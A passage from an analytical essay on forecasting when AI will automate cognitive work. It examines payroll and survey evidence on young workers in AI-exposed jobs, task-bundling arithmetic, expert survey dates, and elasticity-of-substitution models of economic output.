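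This may reconcile the freelance results with the largest trial of single tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. They found that AI improves almost entirely through gradual gains on most tasks at once ("rising tides") rather than sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks ("crashing waves"). They included only text tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so their evidence doesn't cover the ring or the floor plan. Gradual gains on single tasks are also compatible with a sudden rise in finished projects.

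### Young workers in payroll records

The longest-running evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 update uses ADP data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using the β version of Eloundou and colleagues' index.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two exposed fifths is therefore 0.89 / 1.10, or 81%, of what it would have been had it grown as fast as in the other three, which gives the headline gap of 19%. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave a gap of 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages in the most exposed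 fifth grew by 4%, against 6% for the whole sample.

Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not by firing people. Young workers in those jobs left or lost them less often than before, and departures fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly changed, though the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in the best-paid exposed jobs.

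Two findings link the gap more closely to AI than to office work in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used logs of Claude conversations to separate occupations in which people mostly have AI do tasks (automation) from those in which it mostly helps them (assistance). Among workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in automation is associated with about 10% lower employment, while the association with assistance is close to zero. The link with automation weakens steadily with age, and among workers over 40, more assistance is associated with slightly higher employment.

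The gap also appears among jobs that Dingel and Neiman class as impossible to do from home. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, have highly exposed tasks but work at a counter or a front desk. Therapists and lawyers can work from home but are less exposed. If AI is causing the gap, it is affecting the screen-based parts of in-person jobs as well as jobs that need only a screen, so counting only remote jobs would miss some of the effect.

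Education weakens the case considerably. The table gives the employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, adjusted for other features of the occupations. One sample contains firms present since 2018 and the other firms present since 2021.

| Adjustment | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
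| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

None of the figures in the last two rows is statistically significant at the 5% level. AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, so jobs with many graduates are also the most exposed. Adjusting for graduates might remove the effect of a separate problem, such as the pandemic's damage to students' education, or it might remove the effect of AI itself. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range, which seems right, and they don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

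Part of the gap also reverses a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, roughly 17 points more than the boom added. Frank and colleagues had already found exposed jobs weakening before ChatGPT, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of employment studies, describes a similar early decline in job adverts. A return to normal should have ended by late 2022, when the pre-boom balance was back, but the decline continued for more than three years after that, including after interest rates had stopped rising.

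The gap began to open in 2023, but even in October 2025 the best agent in the trials could finish only 2.5% of freelance projects, so firms can't have been replacing whole junior jobs with AI in most fields. If AI caused the early gap, it probably did so by letting experienced staff handle tasks they used to pass to juniors, or by making employers wary of hiring people they might not need. Customer support and routine drafting may be exceptions, because a firm can hand that work to AI one request at a time.

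### National surveys and the occupational mix

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, than in their ADP payroll data. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the survey, it fell by 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

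The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, where most work happens on a screen (23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey). They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones. Some of that difference may come from the survey's weights, which the Census Bureau changed after revising its estimates of immigration. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey is 4.7 points. The payroll sample is biased towards large, established firms, so a graduate who joined a start-up instead of a bank would look like a missing job.

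The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found no discernible disruption to the whole labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). beSpacific's summary, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), says that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was widespread. It adds that measures of exposure and automation had no visible relation to employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* (2026) similarly reports that turnover was stable and that unemployment was not lasting longer in exposed jobs.

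These results contradict the payroll study less than they seem to. A standard measure of change in the occupational mix is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of workers. In the ADP data, people aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022, so at most 5.7% of all workers were young and in exposed jobs. Losing 19% of those jobs, the size of the gap among young workers, would remove about 1.1% of employment. That would move the measure by about one point in three and a half years, or by less if firms hired older people into the same occupations.

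A change that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy. It is also hard to detect directly in the monthly Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. Brookings notes that the survey's sample is much smaller than ADP's, which makes it hard to study narrow age groups by exposure. The Yale results are good evidence against mass displacement so far, but weak evidence against serious harm to people starting office careers.

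Even the ADP data leave out the workers whose work is most like what the trials test. The data cover employees on a payroll, while the Remote Labor Index tests projects that clients buy from freelancers. When clients stop commissioning blog posts, as many on Upwork seem to have done, freelancers can lose work without anyone recording a lost job, so employment statistics may show the change late or not at all.

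## How far do these problems move the forecast date?

Two forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving could still give dates years apart if one counts tasks and the other counts whole jobs. O\*NET lists about 20 tasks per occupation. Suppose that every occupation has exactly 20 and that AI can do each task with probability p, independently of the others. AI can then do all 20 tasks in a share p²⁰ of occupations. If AI can do 90% of tasks, it can do every task in only about 12% of occupations. That share rises to 36% at p = 0.95, 50% at about 0.966, and 82% at 0.99.

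The expert panel's definition of AGI requires AI to beat professionals on only 90% of an occupation's non-physical tasks, which is 18 of the 20 for a job done wholly at a desk. If p is the chance that AI beats professionals on each task, half of occupations pass when p is about 0.87, and 92% pass at 0.95. But the panel also requires every qualifying occupation to pass. With several hundred of them, p has to be about 0.99 for that to be more likely than not.

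### Where the hard tasks fall

The independence assumption is convenient but certainly wrong. Suppose that AI can do 95% of all tasks, or 19 in 20. If the remaining tasks are spread evenly, with one site visit or signature in every job, no occupation is fully automatable. If they are all concentrated in a few occupations where AI can do nothing, 95% of occupations are fully automatable. The 36% from the simple formula lies between these extremes.

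Epoch AI's counts of remote-feasible tasks (34% of all tasks, all of the top three in 18% of occupations and all of the top five in 13%) allow a rough estimate of how much tasks cluster. If each occupation has its own value of p, drawn from a beta distribution (a standard curve for probabilities that vary from case to case), one choice of curve fits all three figures. It implies a correlation of about 0.5 between tasks in the same job. The table applies the same amount of clustering to automation:

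| Average p | All 20 tasks, independent | All 20 tasks, clustered | At least 18 tasks, independent | At least 18 tasks, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 6% | 62% | 51% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.966 | 50% | 89% | 97% | 93% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 97% | 99.9% | 98% |

Clustering brings the date forward a lot if the forecast counts fully automatable occupations. With clustering, half of all occupations are fully automatable when p is about 0.81. Under the 90% rule, clustering speeds up the forecast early on and then slows it slightly, because the occupations that resist AI fail this easier test too.

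Tasks that are hard for AI may not cluster in particular jobs the way remote-feasible tasks do. Much of the remote-feasible clustering arises because some jobs, such as bricklaying, are entirely physical and others, such as bookkeeping, are done entirely on a screen. Among desk jobs, the tasks that are hard for AI may be spread more evenly, since many of those jobs include one difficult client or one decision that somebody has to defend. The true figures for desk jobs would then be closer to the independent columns, or below them.

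A trend in AI's success rate can turn these thresholds into years, very roughly. Mertens and colleagues found that AI completed text tasks that take people about an hour and a half with roughly 60% success in the spring of 2024 and more than 70% by the summer of 2025. They project 88–97% by 2030 for most text tasks. Suppose that the odds of success keep growing at the same rate (they went from 1.5 to about 2.3 in 15 months) and that the success rate can stand in for p:

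| Half of occupations pass if AI can do | p needed | Date on this trend |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks, independent | 0.966 | Late 2032 |
| At least 18 tasks, independent | 0.87 | Mid-2028 |
| All 20 tasks, clustered | 0.81 | Spring 2027 |
| At least 18 tasks, clustered | 0.72 | Late 2025 |

The last of these dates has already passed, and AI could not do half of all jobs in 2025. Producing minimally acceptable text 70% of the time falls far short of reliably doing 70% of a job's tasks, so the dates are useless as forecasts. The gaps between them are more informative. Allowing two failures out of 20 moves the date by about four years, and clustering moves it by more than five. If the odds grew half as fast, these gaps would double.

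### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

A gap of 69 years is much harder to explain with this arithmetic. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The pooled forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, and a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The years 2047 and 2116 are when the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, although people often call them medians.

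On a literal reading, the two dates should be about the same, because if AI can do every task, p is 1 and so is p²⁰. Bundling could separate them only if respondents took "every task" to mean nearly every task, or thought an occupation also involved coordinating its tasks and taking responsibility for the result. Both readings are plausible, but on the trend above, going from 95% to 99% of tasks takes less than five years.

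Question wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance by a given year. For the question about all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. The researchers who answered about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date.

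Some respondents may have thought of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work, in which case the gap would partly reflect their expectations about robots. Others may have forecast adoption, although they were told in both questions to consider only feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it describes the date for occupations as requiring economic deployment.

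Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but framing probably explains most of it. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it assigns questions to respondents at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The gap also appeared in both 2016, when the task date was 75 years earlier than the occupation date, and 2022, when it was 104 years earlier.

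The 2116 figure is also weak because respondents who gave chances for set years usually considered only 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and 2116 is more than 40 years beyond the last of these. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning the answers into a date means fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

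AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with "sooner than we thought" in the title. Earlier dates don't necessarily close the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years closer and the forecast for occupations 48 years closer, but they were still 69 years apart.

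Both dates are forecasts for physical as well as cognitive work. So 2047 is probably later than AI researchers expected AI to take over office jobs, even going by their views in 2023.

### What automating remote work would do to output

A date for when AI can do all remote-feasible work leaves open how much the economy would change, and that depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution. Epoch AI, in the same analysis that produced the 34% figure, used the standard formula:

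Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Y is output, R and N are the amounts of remote and non-remote work, and A is the level of technology. The weight α is set at 0.34, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so each addition of remote work raises output by less, and output approaches a limit set by the amount of non-remote work. If σ is above 1, remote work can replace non-remote work, and output keeps growing as long as remote work does.

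Epoch AI supposes that digital workers multiply R by 100 to 1,000 and that about half of the displaced people move to non-remote work. With 34% of workers doing remote work, that raises N from 66% of the workforce to 83%, or by a factor of 1.26. If R grows 100-fold, the formula gives:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output, as a multiple of today's | Remote work's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0% |
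| 0.25 | 1.4 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 34% |
| 4 | 26 | 93% |
| 10 | 31 | 96% |

Epoch AI published scenarios for an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, where output about doubles, and of 10, where it grows more than tenfold. It compares the low case with farming, which machines made so productive that it is now only 1–2% of the US economy. The high case is more like British textiles in the Industrial Revolution, which grew in importance as machines took over the work.

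Epoch AI thinks the high case is more likely, mainly because of the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home, and output fell by only about 9%, partly because some people stopped working altogether. Fitting the formula to US data since 2008 gives an elasticity of 12.9, but Epoch AI advises treating this figure with great caution.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2020, accountants did their jobs from home while nurses and warehouse staff kept going in to work. The pandemic showed that people could do many office tasks elsewhere, but not that more accounting could make up for less nursing. Epoch AI raises a version of this objection and replies that if a large amount of work can be done remotely, the gains from automation would also be large. That is true, but it supports a higher α, not a higher σ.

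Epoch AI also cites an analysis of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. Most fall between 1 and 3, though the true value may be nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. But skilled and unskilled workers often do some of the same tasks, and the estimates come from modest changes in their relative numbers, far smaller than a hundredfold increase in one kind of work.

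Epoch AI calls an elasticity of 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound, based on how poorly other goods replace food. Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute use the same number as their main assumption, based on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and that Jones and Tonetti assume a value even lower than 0.5, which Jones and Tonetti bound with evidence on how easily capital replaces labour. Their reasoning is presumably that when machines get cheaper, firms buy more of what machines already make and also give machines more tasks. The measured ease of replacing labour includes both effects, so the elasticity between tasks alone must be smaller.

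Epoch AI's elasticity of substitution is between two broad groups of work, while Korinek and colleagues' is between individual pieces of work. In their model, a contract review by AI and one by a person are as hard to substitute for each other as a contract review and a sales call. That seems too strict, at least for routine contracts, and probably means the model understates the effect on lawyers. A low elasticity is easier to believe between cognitive and physical work, because no amount of financial analysis can replace bathing a patient.

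A low elasticity does not delay the date when AI can do cognitive work. It means that GDP then rises by less than people might expect, while physical workers' pay rises by a lot.

### The case for earlier dates

The 20-task calculation assumes that jobs stay fixed, but firms can reorganize them. Suppose a surveyor's job has 18 tasks that AI can do and two that need somebody on site. A firm can send a less-trained person with a camera to follow the AI's instructions, and keep one licensed surveyor to sign for several sites. Most of the surveyor's old job is then gone, even though AI's physical abilities haven't improved. The Utah prescription pilot goes further, because the doctor whose name is on the prescription may not have to do anything.

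If this kind of redesign is cheap, the threshold for automation is closer to most of the tasks than to all of them, and the forecast date would be years earlier. Handovers have a cost, as Garicano's work on bundles shows, and the surveyor who signs must still understand what she is signing. But firms have a strong reason to pay that cost once AI does 18 of 20 tasks for very little. Over a decade or two, the elasticity between remote and physical work would rise for the same reason.

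Robots may also improve faster than Korinek and colleagues' scenarios allow. If AI systems speed up robotics research, the tasks that prevent the automation of nursing and surveying would dwindle soon after the cognitive ones.

The expert panel's record is another reason to suspect that its dates, including its median of 2050 for AGI, are too late. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest software task that AI could do with 80% success was about an hour and a half long. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year therefore arrived within three weeks.

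### The case for later dates

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, argued that no milestone a company could reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes seriously the idea that AI will speed up its own development. But people would still have to rearrange jobs, rules and firms around it, and he mostly expects jobs to change radically, not disappear.

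Forecasters' beliefs give some support to the gap between ability and effect. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports a survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, of academic economists, staff at leading AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Most respondents expected significant AI progress but no transformation of the economy in the near term. Much has happened since February, and a majority of experts can be wrong, but it is striking that people who work at AI companies were among them.

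Work that needs only a screen has also turned out to be harder for AI than benchmark scores suggested. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored AI systems on Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%. Progress has been fast, since a colleague who tried to automate his own job in February found that AI failed every task. But 65% is far below the 95% in the 20-task calculation, and if the missing third is spread across every project, somebody still has to finish each one.

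The last few percentage points may also take the longest. The trend in success rates above assumes that going from 95% to 99% takes about as long as going from 80% to 95%, and there is little evidence for or against this. If the remaining failures come from things that firms don't record, such as why a client left, more capable models might not fix them until the firms change what they record.

Past forecasts don't show whether the earlier or later dates are right. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted AI's progress in 2025 about equally well. They disagree less about next year's benchmark results than about what those results imply. The case for later dates is strongest for jobs disappearing and weakest for AI becoming able to do each task in a desk job, where recent surprises have mostly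 been advances that came sooner than expected.

### What a forecast should state

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The expert panel's question specifies more than most but still leaves out which occupations qualify. A forecast of when AI will automate cognitive work should state:

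- Which occupations and tasks it covers, and how it treats jobs like nursing that mix several kinds of work.
- What share of tasks AI must be able to do, and whether that applies to each occupation or to the average. AI that could do 95% of all tasks might be able to do every task in anything from 0% to 95% of occupations.
- Which worker AI has to match, how often it has to succeed, and whether anyone checks the result.
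- What it may cost, including the time of the people who check it.
- Whether interpersonal tasks count when the customer or patient would refuse a machine.
- What people may still supply, such as hands, a signature or a well-prepared set of files. Cotra's "adequacy" milestone allows no human help at all but lets output collapse, since it requires only that machines keep a sector producing something.
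- Whether the date is for AI's ability, its use by firms or the loss of jobs. A forecast about output or wages also needs an elasticity of substitution.
- What it takes for granted, such as no deliberate slowdown, no leap in robotics or, in the panel's case, the event happening at all.
- How anyone will be able to tell that it has happened, whether by a test, a vote of experts or an employer's choice.
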